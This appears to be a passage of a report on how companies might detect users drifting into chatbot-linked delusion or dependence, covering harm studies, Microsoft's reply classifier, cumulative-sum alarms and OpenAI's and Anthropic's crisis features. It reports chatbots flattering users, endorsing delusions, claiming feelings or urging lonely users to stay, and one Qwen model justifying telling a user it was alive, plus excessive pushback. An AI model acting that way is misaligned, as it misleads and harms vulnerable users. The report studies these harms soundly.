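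The study can't show much about drift. Only 63 people's records had usable dates, and half of those records covered no more than a few hours.

### 185 reports of harm

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examines written accounts instead of chat logs. The Human Line Project collected them through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and those with too little detail, the researchers had 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

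The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, though only 64 reports included this figure. The median duration of symptoms was four months, based on 84 reports. The two sets of reports don't cover all the same people, but the figures suggest that many had used a chatbot for months before their symptoms began. In those cases, a company would have a record of the person's ordinary use to compare with their later use.

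Pairs of clinicians judged whether each account described delusions, and a third clinician settled disagreements. They concluded that 102 accounts (55.1%) did. Before the third clinician stepped in, the pairs agreed 70.8% of the time, which is only moderate agreement (kappa 0.52). Many accounts were short and didn't explain how firmly the person held a belief. A company's reviewers would have the whole conversation but would usually lack a relative's description of how the person was behaving at home.

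Loss of insight, meaning the person did not recognise the beliefs as delusions, was 38 percentage points more common in accounts by other people than in first-hand ones. This may be because people in the middle of a delusion seldom report one. The Stanford logs probably underrepresent these people too, since most people who donate a log have realised that something went wrong. The two studies recruited partly through the same support group and may include some of the same people, so they are not fully independent.

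In the accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. That fits the theory that GPT-4o's sycophancy was to blame, and ChatGPT also began to remember earlier chats in April. But the website form opened in August, and people would have been most likely to report recent harm.

### The missing comparison

All 19 people in the Stanford logs exchanged messages with metaphysical themes, such as souls, awakening and the sacred. This would help a company find others like them only if such messages are much rarer among people who are fine. The value of any warning sign depends on a ratio:

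odds after a flag = odds before × (share of harmed users with the sign ÷ share of other users with it)

Suppose that 90% of harmed users have many conversations of this kind, but so do 30% of novelists, role-players and religious users. With these invented figures, flagging people who have many such conversations would flag harmed users three times as often as the others. If one in 1,000 people in these groups is drifting toward delusion, then about three in 1,000 of the people flagged would be. For half of the flags to be right, harmed users would have to be flagged about 1,000 times as often as the others.

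A warning sign would seem far more useful if the comparison users mostly asked about recipes. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) did have a comparison group, but it has this weakness. It used Reddit posts to create simulated users and had them talk to three chatbots for 34 turns. Delusion-related language increased among simulated users based on people who posted often in forums about paranoia, hearing voices and similar experiences. It stayed level or fell among those based on people from forums about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

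The researchers measured this language with a classifier trained to distinguish posts from the two sets of forums. Its scores may therefore partly reflect the subject of a conversation, and a novelist writing a paranoid narrator might also score highly. The simulated users were language models instructed to imitate the original posts, so their language may have changed in ways a real person's would not.

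Moore and colleagues told their labelling model not to count stories, jokes or common religious beliefs as delusional thinking. But people can move from fiction into delusion. One participant worked at length on a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character and fell in love with that character. Another began with stories about cosmology and eventually identified the chatbot with a mystical being from them. To catch these two cases, a classifier would have to detect when the person stopped treating the story as fiction.

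Chatbots can also get this wrong. In tests for *DelusionEval*, one Qwen model's written reasoning justified telling a user it was alive on the grounds that this was true within the narrative. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by manually removing 41 role-play transcripts, more than a quarter of their collection. This made their results easier to interpret but also excluded some of the people a classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

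Because their tool produces false positives, Moore and colleagues recommend it only for broad statistics or as a first filter before people review the results. They don't intend it to detect delusional conversations in general.

As with Brooks's chats, a company could supply the missing comparison by applying the same codes to the chats of similar users, including novelists, role-players and religious users. Most of the effort would have to go into these comparison users. If all 19 harmed people show a sign, the true share among harmed users is probably at least 82%, which is accurate enough to be useful. But showing that the ratio is close to 1,000 would again take more than 3,000 comparison users with no false flags.

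## Microsoft's detector, and how single flags become an alarm about a trajectory

To follow its users for months, a company needs a classifier cheap enough to run on every message and a rule for deciding when a user's flags together indicate drift. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such a classifier, which they built at Microsoft, in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. For the rule, a company could use a test that a statistician devised in the 1950s to monitor factories.

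### Flagging replies instead of harm

Akpinar and colleagues look for eight chatbot behaviours that could plausibly contribute to harm and that show in a single reply. They don't try to detect harm to the user, because it may build up over many conversations and depends on personal circumstances that a company mostly can't see. For example, an affectionate reply might comfort one person and deepen another's dependence.

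| Behaviour | Example that counts | Example that doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming consciousness | Wanting to go on existing | Summarising a debate about machine consciousness |
| Claiming human experience | Memories of a childhood | A story clearly framed as an illustration |
| Claiming a body | Sitting next to the user | Having searched the web |
| Claiming emotions | Missing the user | "I'm happy to help" |
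| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay because it would be lonely | Offering more help later |
| Encouraging the user to replace people | Claiming to be better than friends | Describing itself as an addition to other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | Promising never to question the user's decisions | Supporting one particular decision |
| Encouraging privacy violations | Explaining how to track someone secretly | Advice about the user's own accounts |

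Looking only at replies has practical advantages. A company can change how its model behaves but not how its users live, and nobody has to label the users' own messages, which are usually more sensitive.

The detector misses much of what happened in the known cases. None of the eight behaviours covers endorsing a delusion or telling users that their ideas are historic. ChatGPT agreed with Allan Brooks almost constantly, but that is different from promising to agree with whatever he wrote next, so the detector might have flagged little of his conversation. It would also miss someone who asked a chatbot what to eat and wear sixty times a day and received sensible answers. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they chose the behaviours partly because they are easy to measure.

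### Synthetic training data

Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so Akpinar and colleagues generated their own. They wrote a definition of each behaviour, with examples and exceptions. ASSERT, an open-source Microsoft program, divided each definition into 20 subtypes and produced 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour. The researchers ran these on Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

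Another model, GPT-5.4.2, played the user in the longer scenarios. It then judged every reply three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. (It did not reliably give verdicts on privacy violations, so DeepSeek judged those.)

This produced 47,062 replies with 373,873 labels, of which only 2.7% were positive. Each message was meant to provoke one behaviour, but the models often didn't show it, and each reply was labelled for all eight behaviours. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. Agreement by behaviour ranged from 83.1% to 98.9%.

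The longer scenarios lasted at most six turns, and the researchers left out requests for fiction or role-play. The training data therefore contain nothing like a months-long conversation and little of the role-play common on companion apps.

### A cheap screen and a costly judge

Microsoft's detector is a cascade, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but its first stage is much simpler than a language model. A program turns each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. For each behaviour, a logistic regression multiplies those numbers by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Akpinar and colleagues set the probability cutoff for each behaviour as high as they could while catching at least 90% of the true cases in a development set.

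Whatever passes this screen goes to a language model, which judges it three times. The cascade raises a flag only if both stages agree. The table shows results, averaged over the eight behaviours, on a held-out test set that a person labelled.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Calls to the language model saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression alone | 0.76 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Language model alone | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0% |
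| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 73% |

The cascade lost very little recall and had the best precision. It reduced calls far more on the ordinary conversations in WildChat, by 97.1%, because they rarely contain anything like these behaviours and the regression could filter out nearly all of them. Judging a million replies three times for each of eight behaviours would take 24 million calls without the cascade, and about 700,000 with it at the WildChat rate.

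Requiring two models to agree should remove many false flags, but only if the models make different mistakes. In the test, the regression passed 27% of the reply-and-behaviour pairs to the language model. If the language model's false flags had fallen at random among the harmless pairs, the regression would have removed nearly three-quarters of them or more. Judging by the average precisions, it removed only about a third. The regression was trained on labels from the same language model, so it probably learned some of that model's mistakes.

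### Precision in ordinary traffic

Akpinar and colleagues measured the precision of 0.86 on a test set deliberately rich in positive cases, so, as with the companion-app detectors, precision will be lower in ordinary traffic. Suppose a quarter of the test pairs were positive (an invented figure). With precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76, the classifier's specificity would be about 96%. In traffic where one reply in 1,000 contained a given behaviour, the same classifier would have a precision of only about 2%.

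That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The harmless replies in the test set came from attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so they were harder to tell apart from real cases than an ordinary reply, such as a recipe, would be. In a sample of 10,066 WildChat replies, the cascade flagged each behaviour in at most 0.2% of them, so its specificity for each was at least 99.8%. If 0.1% of replies contained a behaviour, and the cascade caught 76% of those while flagging 0.2% of all replies, its precision would be 38%.

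Akpinar and colleagues give no measured precision for WildChat. Two of the flags they quote are "I used to have a Roblox account" and "What a pity and a great sorrow for me", which both fit the definitions but are not worrying. One of their WildChat figures also looks wrong. They report that the cascade flagged at least one behaviour in 1.5% of replies and the language model alone in only 0.4%. The cascade flags only what the language model confirms, so it should not flag more than the language model alone, unless the model's classifications changed a great deal between runs.

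They did check flags by hand on two other collections of real conversations. Precision was 96.6% on 177 replies from the logs of people who had experienced delusions, and about 76% on conversations with the companion app Replika that users had posted to Reddit. The Replika figure is imprecise because it comes from a sample of 100 flags.

Role-play complicated detection here too. The language model alone flagged 26.7% of Replika's replies for claiming a body, and most of those contained stage directions between asterisks, such as a hug. It is hard to say whether these flags were mistakes, because a written hug means little in a story but might matter a great deal to someone who believes the chatbot loves them.

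### Flags come in clusters

To see how flags are spread over a conversation, Akpinar and colleagues ran the cascade on 6,237 replies from DelusionEval, which Moore and colleagues built from harmed users' logs. They calculated a lift for each behaviour:

persistence lift = share flagged among replies that follow a flagged reply ÷ share flagged among all replies

A lift of 1 would mean that one flag reveals nothing about the next reply. The lifts ranged from about 3.6 for claiming emotions to 7.3 for reinforcing attachment. If the cascade flagged 4% of all replies for reinforcing attachment, for example, it would flag 29% of those that came right after such a reply. Different behaviours also tended to appear together. Once a reply showed one of them, the others were between 3.6 and 15.3 times as common in it as usual. (There were too few privacy violations to include.)

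These figures don't show that one bad reply leads to another. Suppose a quarter of conversations have flags on a random 20% of their replies and the rest have none. Overall, 5% of replies have a flag, but after a flagged reply the chance of another is 20%, because the conversation must be one of those with flags. The lift is 4 even though the flags fall at random within each conversation.

Repeated flags are more informative about a conversation than a single flag. Nguyen and colleagues, who studied dependence on companion apps, recommend that companies respond to recurring and compounding patterns instead of isolated signals. But Akpinar and colleagues caution that their flags "should not be used to make judgments about specific users or conversations". They designed the detector to monitor the model, for instance to check whether an update makes it more likely to ask lonely users to stay.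 They leave the question of which patterns of flags predict harm to future research.

### What to compare a user with

Turning flags into an alarm about a user is a form of anomaly detection, which means searching for records that differ from the norm, so the company first has to decide what counts as normal.

A monitoring system can compare users with their own past. Suppose someone sends 350 messages a week and a classifier normally flags 2% of them, or seven. That number would typically vary by two or three by chance, so a week with 20 flags would stand out. This method avoids false alarms about a novelist who has always written about conspiracies, because the novelist's normal count is already high. For the same reason, it misses someone who was already deluded when they opened the account.

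Comparing each user with similar users could find that person. It also accounts for events that affect everybody, like a popular new film about secret agents. But the result depends heavily on who counts as similar. The novelist looks ill when compared with people who ask for recipes, and a deluded person may go unnoticed among people who role-play secret missions every night.

The company also has to decide what to track. Hours of use are easy to measure, but *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) found that the purpose of use mattered more. The researchers surveyed 114 adults a year after asking them why they used chatbots. People with stronger motives, whether practical or social, later reported more problematic use. Using chatbots to manage feelings accounted for much more of this link than frequency of use did, even among people whose motives were practical.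 Of the personal characteristics they examined, including loneliness and mental health, only age was reliably associated with problematic use.

A company could see in its logs when a user shifts from asking about spreadsheets to talking about feelings, though Suh and colleagues didn't test this. Although their study ran for a year, they asked about emotional use and problematic use in the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which came first. Their scale for problematic use also covers turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety, so some of the link between the two comes from overlap in what they measure.

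### Fitting a slope

One way to measure change is to fit a line to each user's flags over time, as OpenAI did in its study with MIT. The company then needs the slope's standard error, which measures how much the slope would vary by chance. For the person who sends 350 messages a week, eight weekly totals give a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points a week. A rise of 0.35 points a week would be about three standard errors, which chance alone is unlikely to produce in any one person. But among ten million harmless users, about 13,500 would have a slope at least three standard errors above zero.

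A rise is harder to detect in people who write less. For someone who sends 35 messages a week, the rise would have to be about 1.1 points a week to stand out as clearly.

Researchers can also analyse many users together with a mixed-effects model, for example:

flag rate = general level + user's own level + slope × week + chance variation

Because each user has their own level, the novelist's high rate doesn't look like a change. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used models like this to study how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users over four weeks. The chatbots' replies changed, but the mix of vulnerable states users brought to them showed no detectable shift. (Users may still have disclosed more within each state.) A user's rate can therefore rise because of changes in the chatbot rather than in the user.

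### The cumulative-sum test

A slope covers a fixed period, but nobody knows in advance when a user will begin to drift. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, gets around this by updating a score after every message. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge proposed it in 1954 for detecting when the quality of a factory's output had changed. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give the formula:

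*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ)

*W*ₙ is the score after *n* messages and starts at zero. *Z*ₙ is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the latest result if the user has changed, divided by its probability if the user has not. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose a classifier normally flags 2% of a person's messages, and that during drift it flags 20%. (These are invented rates, though Microsoft's cascade did flag 14.9% of the replies in DelusionEval.) Each message then changes the score by one of two amounts:

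- with a flag, ln(0.20 ÷ 0.02) = +2.30
- without a flag, ln(0.80 ÷ 0.98) = −0.20

In ordinary use, the losses outweigh the gains by an average of 0.15 per message, so the score keeps returning to zero. During drift, it rises by an average of 0.30 per message. The floor at zero is essential because without it, a year of ordinary use at 50 messages a day would push the score down to about −2,800, and drift would take six months to bring it back to zero.

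The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. If it wants no more than one per user in ten years, at 50 messages a day, that is one in 182,500 messages. Setting the threshold at the natural logarithm of that number, 12.1, guarantees that false alarms are at least that far apart on average. The delay before the test detects real drift is roughly

threshold ÷ average rise per message = 12.1 ÷ 0.298 = 41 messages

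That is less than a day's use. If the classifier flagged every fifth message, the score would reach 12.7 on the fortieth.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that when the limit on false alarms is strict, no test with the same limit has a much shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. Both proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the rates before and after the change are known.

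At one false alarm per user every ten years, ten million such users would produce up to about 2,700 false alarms a day. Suppose that 0.1% of them were drifting at any given time, for eight weeks each. About 180 people would begin to drift every day, so even if the test caught them all, only about 6% of the alarms might be right. The table shows the effect of changing the threshold.

| Average time between false alarms, per user | Threshold | Messages before detection | False alarms a day, at most | Share of alarms that are right, at least |
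| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 9.8 | 33 | 27,000 | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 12.1 | 41 | 2,700 | 6% |
| 100 years | 14.4 | 48 | 270 | 40% |
| 1,000 years | 16.7 | 56 | 27 | 87% |

In theory, raising the threshold enough to delay detection by another 15 messages cuts false alarms by a factor of 100, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If real conversations behaved like this, a company could find most drifting users within two days and rarely bother anyone else.

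### Why real users are harder to monitor

The example's biggest weakness is that it assumes flags are independent, which real flags aren't. At a threshold of 12.1, six flags in a row are enough to set off the alarm. Suppose a harmless user's flags always come six in a row, once every 300 messages, perhaps when the user is writing a tense chapter. The classifier still flags 2% of this user's messages, as in the example, but the alarm goes off every six days instead of every ten years.

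Even with milder clustering, where each flag made a flag on the next message five times as likely, runs of six flags would be about 3,000 times as common as if flags were independent. A fivefold increase is within the range that Akpinar and colleagues found, but their data come from harmed users' conversations. Nobody has published the equivalent for harmless users, so the true number of false alarms is unknown.

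Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, note that the average time between false alarms may be a poor measure when observations depend on one another. An alternative is to limit the chance of a false alarm in any fixed period, such as a month. A company could also score whole days or conversations instead of messages, so that one tense chapter counts only once. Detection would then take days or weeks, which might still be soon enough for a decline as slow as the Danish student's.

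Different users also have different baselines. In the example, the score rises on average whenever the classifier flags more than 8.1% of a person's messages, so a novelist with a steady rate of 10% would set off an alarm every few days without having changed. The company could calculate a baseline for each person, but each estimate would take time to become accurate. Seven flags in a first week of 350 messages are compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 4%. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, observes that most research in the field assumes a known baseline when setting the false-alarm rate.

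Nobody knows the size of the change in advance either. Lorden also studied a version of CUSUM that tests for a range of possible changes at once, but small changes still take a long time to detect. Even a test designed for a rise from 2% to 4% would need about 1,500 messages, or a month at 50 a day.

The example also assumes the person changes overnight. If the flag rate rose steadily from 2% to 20% over eight weeks, it would stay below 8.1% for the first 19 days, and the score would tend to fall back to zero during that time.

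Slow drift is also hard to detect if the company keeps updating each user's baseline. Suppose someone's flag rate grows by a tenth every week. After 24 weeks it has risen from 2% to nearly 20%, but in any one week it is only about 26% above the average of the previous four. For someone who sends 350 messages a week, that is never much more than two standard deviations above normal, which often happens to harmless users. Keeping the original baseline would solve this, but it would also raise alarms about people who had started writing a novel or taken up meditation.

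A new chatbot model can change every user's flag rate at once. If an update like HH raised the rate from 2% to 10% for all users, millions of alarms would go off within a week or so. The company could prevent this by comparing each user with the current average, but it would then miss any harm the update did to most users, so it would need to monitor the average separately. An update to the classifier could also shift flag rates, even if the conversations hadn't changed.

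Finally, the test needs a complete history. Someone who divides their messages equally between two accounts would write about 82 messages in total before either account set off the alarm. If the company didn't link conversations, the score would start from zero in each one. A 20-message conversation during drift would contain four flags on average, but an alarm needs at least six.

CUSUM has an advantage when users delete their chats or the company keeps them only briefly, because it needs only each user's latest score. The company could discard the messages and even the flags, but then nobody could check whether an alarm was right or recalculate the scores after discovering a fault in the classifier.

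### Feeding a delusion score back to the chatbot

Tracking a score can be useful even if nobody receives an alarm. In the Reddit-based simulation by Shimgekar and colleagues, the score for delusion-related language, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.02 per turn among the simulated users based on people from forums about paranoia and similar experiences. The increase must have slowed toward the end, because with an average score of 0.75, a steady rise over 34 turns would have ended at about 1.1, above the maximum.

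The researchers then repeated the conversations, but gave the chatbot the score of the user's latest message before each reply. The scores now fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots replied more cautiously and elaborated less on the simulated users' beliefs. Two people read 100 conversations without relying on the scores, and their judgements of whether delusional language was increasing matched the experimental condition 88% of the time.

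This approach is appealing because it requires no retraining and doesn't reveal the user's identity to any employee. A false alarm would also do little harm, since the novelist would just get some annoyingly careful replies. But the simulated users were language models, which tend to go along with whoever they are talking to. A chatbot could easily lower their scores by changing the subject, while a person who had believed something for weeks might argue or switch to another chatbot. A standing instruction to be careful might have worked as well as the score.

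The method uses only the latest message, so it would not react to a slow change until individual messages looked delusional. A company could give the chatbot a running score like CUSUM's instead, though Shimgekar and colleagues didn't try this.

Chatbots can't be relied on to notice a slow decline by themselves. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) simulated a user who treated a chatbot as a trusted companion and gradually developed psychosis, starting with early warning signs. Models differed widely in how long they took to recognise the problem, and in some cases their recognition was unstable.

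### No published test on real users

As of December 2026, no company or research group appears to have published a test of user-level drift detection on real deployment data. Phang and colleagues came close by fitting lines to heavy users' labels, but they didn't check whether the people with rising lines were in trouble. Among more recent work, the detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tested on donated companion chats come closest, but they judge one message at a time. They also had access to up to five later messages, which a live system could get only by waiting.

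A company could properly test an alarm rule on its own records. It would apply the rule to the full histories of users known to have come to harm, with their permission, and note how many weeks into each decline the alarm went off. It would then apply the rule to a random sample of other users. If 30 people at the example's 50 messages a day went a year without an alarm, the company could be reasonably confident that false alarms occurred no more than once per user every ten years. To support the rate in the table's last row, one every 1,000 years, it would need 3,000 such people to go a year without a false alarm. The company would also need to check each alarm in the random sample, since any of them could be the first sign of a real case.

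## OpenAI's safety summaries and Trusted Contact: acting on a flag, and the cost of being wrong

Knowing that a user is probably in trouble is of little use unless the company can help. In May 2026, OpenAI announced two systems that act on warning signs from real users. Safety summaries carry information about earlier danger into later conversations so that ChatGPT can reply more carefully, and Trusted Contact sends a message to someone the user has chosen. Neither covers delusion or dependence, but a company acting on signs of drift would face the same choices.

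### Safety summaries

A question about medicines is usually harmless, but it may be a warning sign if the person wrote about wanting to die two days earlier. ChatGPT can miss the connection if the two messages are in separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the earlier conversation, which ChatGPT uses later if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. ChatGPT can then try to calm the person, withhold dangerous details or suggest somewhere to get help.

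OpenAI writes safety summaries only in rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a limited time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to write a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. The summaries link a user's conversations on a small scale, because only a few sentences carry over instead of the whole history.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. The table shows how much the rate of safe replies improved.

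| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates of safe replies before or after the change, but the improvements limit how high the earlier rates could have been. If the 52% is a relative increase, the old rate was at most 66%, because anything higher would now exceed 100%. ChatGPT was therefore failing at least a third of the multi-conversation tests about harm to others, or more than half if OpenAI means percentage points. These were deliberately hard cases, so failures in ordinary use were presumably much rarer.

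In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that a third of the notes scored 5 and the rest scored 4 or, if the lowest possible score is 1, that one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The second case would be much worse for users, since a false note that someone had threatened a colleague could affect many later replies. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct a note.

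OpenAI also found that people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes. This is good evidence that the notes don't make ChatGPT worse for most people, but hardly anyone in such a test would have had a false note.

By December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have extended safety summaries beyond self-harm and harm to others, though the May announcement names biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously after warning signs of violence in recent chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but this still concerns harm to others. Allan Brooks and the Danish student could have written to ChatGPT for weeks without triggering a safety summary.

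OpenAI addresses delusion and dependence mainly through how its models reply. Under its rules, ChatGPT should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has also routinely tested new models on isolated delusions and emotional reliance before release. If a model answered every such message well, there would be less need to know the user's history, though a person can also become dependent on sensible answers.

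### Trusted Contact

To use Trusted Contact, an adult names one other adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case. OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the case may be serious, OpenAI notifies the contact by email, text message or app notification.

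The contact doesn't see the conversation. A sample message in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT adds 'Trusted Contacts' for an extra layer of safety* names the user and says they "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". Leaving out the transcript protects the user's privacy, but the contact then can't tell whether reviewers misunderstood a dark joke. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

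Asking for consent in advance makes mistaken alerts less harmful, because the user has chosen who will receive them. It also limits the system to helping people who enrolled. If 1% of people in crisis had enrolled, Trusted Contact would miss at least 99% of people in crisis, however good its classifier was. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Many people may not know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and got no mention of the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. She was using voice, where the feature doesn't yet work. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

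Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs peer support groups, told NPR that people who have had suicidal thoughts wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure about people who had never told anyone about theirs. She said people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot may not be able to persuade them to involve someone else.

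Extending Trusted Contact to delusion would have a similar problem. Someone who has recovered from a psychotic episode might gladly name a sister to watch for another, but a person who has never had one has little reason to enrol, and most of the Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode.

### Anthropic's crisis banner

Anthropic takes a less intrusive approach on Claude.ai. A small model scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts. If it finds any, a banner offers the user a helpline, a chat with a trained professional or other local services. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries, supplies the list of services. Nobody has to read the conversation, and only the user sees the banner.

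The classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. This is reasonable for a banner, because a novelist can ignore it and some people do write about themselves through fiction. It would be a bad rule for Trusted Contact, which might then message the novelist's husband about a scene in a novel.

Like safety summaries, the banner does not cover delusion. Anthropic tries to prevent that harm through training. In simulated conversations in late 2025, its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

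### What a false alarm costs

A company has several possible responses to a flag, and a mistake costs the user much more with some than with others.

| Response | Who learns about the flag | What a harmless user could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More careful reply | Nobody | A useful answer |
| Banner with helplines | The user | A moment's attention |
| Switch to a different model | The user, if they notice | A familiar way of talking |
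| Human review | The company's reviewers | The privacy of the conversation |
| Message to a relative | The relative | Privacy and trust within the family |
| Call to the police | The police, perhaps a court | Reputation or liberty |

Careful replies seem to inconvenience most users very little. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless single messages about suicide, such as questions about prevention research. Models have more trouble with fiction. In 2026, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide.

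A chatbot can also push back too much. Anthropic gave its models old conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5. Some of these conversations may not have needed correcting. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, but found that this could feel excessive to users, so it made Opus push back less.

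Switching models is slightly more intrusive. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. Most people might not notice or care, but the protests over GPT-4o's retirement suggest that someone attached to a particular model could feel they had lost a friend. Those most affected by a false alarm may include people the company is trying to protect.

Human review exposes the conversation to a stranger, even if the reviewer quickly decides that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that its reviewers, who have limited access and are bound to confidentiality, read flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, published by the Pulitzer Center, describes a woman called Sarah who felt as though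 she read people's diaries for a living. A reviewer in the Danish student's case would have been reading an actual diary.

The same article describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing material. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each would take roughly 200,000 hours, a full working week for 5,000 people, even without any false flags. If reviewers read only the messages of the 1% who had enrolled in something like Trusted Contact, 50 people could do it. False alarms are also more dangerous when the team is overloaded, because every harmless conversation in the queue delays a real case.

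A message to a relative can't be taken back. The relative may keep watching someone who was never at risk, or tell other people. Mental illness still carries a stigma, and a mistaken message about delusions might do more damage than one about a single night of distress, because it gives the family a reason to doubt whatever the person says next. If the person believes that relatives are plotting against them, even a correct message could seem to confirm that belief. Nobody appears to have published data on how often any of this happens.

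Teenagers have less say than adults. OpenAI may notify a parent with a linked account if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, though it doesn't share the teenager's conversations. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that since July 2026 OpenAI has also told parents when a linked teenager breaks its rules on violence.

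Someone reported to the police can lose their freedom. OpenAI notifies police when it judges a risk to other people to be imminent and credible, even if the user hasn't named a target, method or time. It made over 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not break down the total, give figures for earlier quarters, or disclose how many referrals led to charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts by country.

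In an earlier case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer. Police accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, but the case is not known to be a false alarm. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages and not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked important evidence, since the replies would show whether ChatGPT had encouraged him. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to examine the full conversation.

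### What a missed case costs

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 when she told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and she later died by suicide. ChatGPT was therefore the only place anyone could have found a warning, and Trusted Contact did not yet exist.

But Rottenberg might not have told ChatGPT either if she had expected it to alert her family. If screening makes people less open, it can lower recall, and tests on old conversations would not detect the drop because people never wrote the messages they held back. People may learn what not to tell a chatbot, just as the Danish student knew what to tell his doctors, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

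Some failures happen after an account is flagged. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge school shooting but did not warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If the allegation is true, a better classifier would not have helped, because the failure was in deciding what to do with the flag.

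Alerts to parents may also be unreliable. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, posed as children in crisis and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all its tests, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, had reported a similar finding a month earlier. Tests with simulated children can't measure how often real ones go unnoticed, but a parent who relies on the alerts might assume nothing is wrong when no alert arrives.

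### When to act

A company has to weigh these costs without knowing which flags are right. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person is a true case, *B* the benefit of acting if they are, and *C* the cost of acting if they aren't. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the company should act when

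*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

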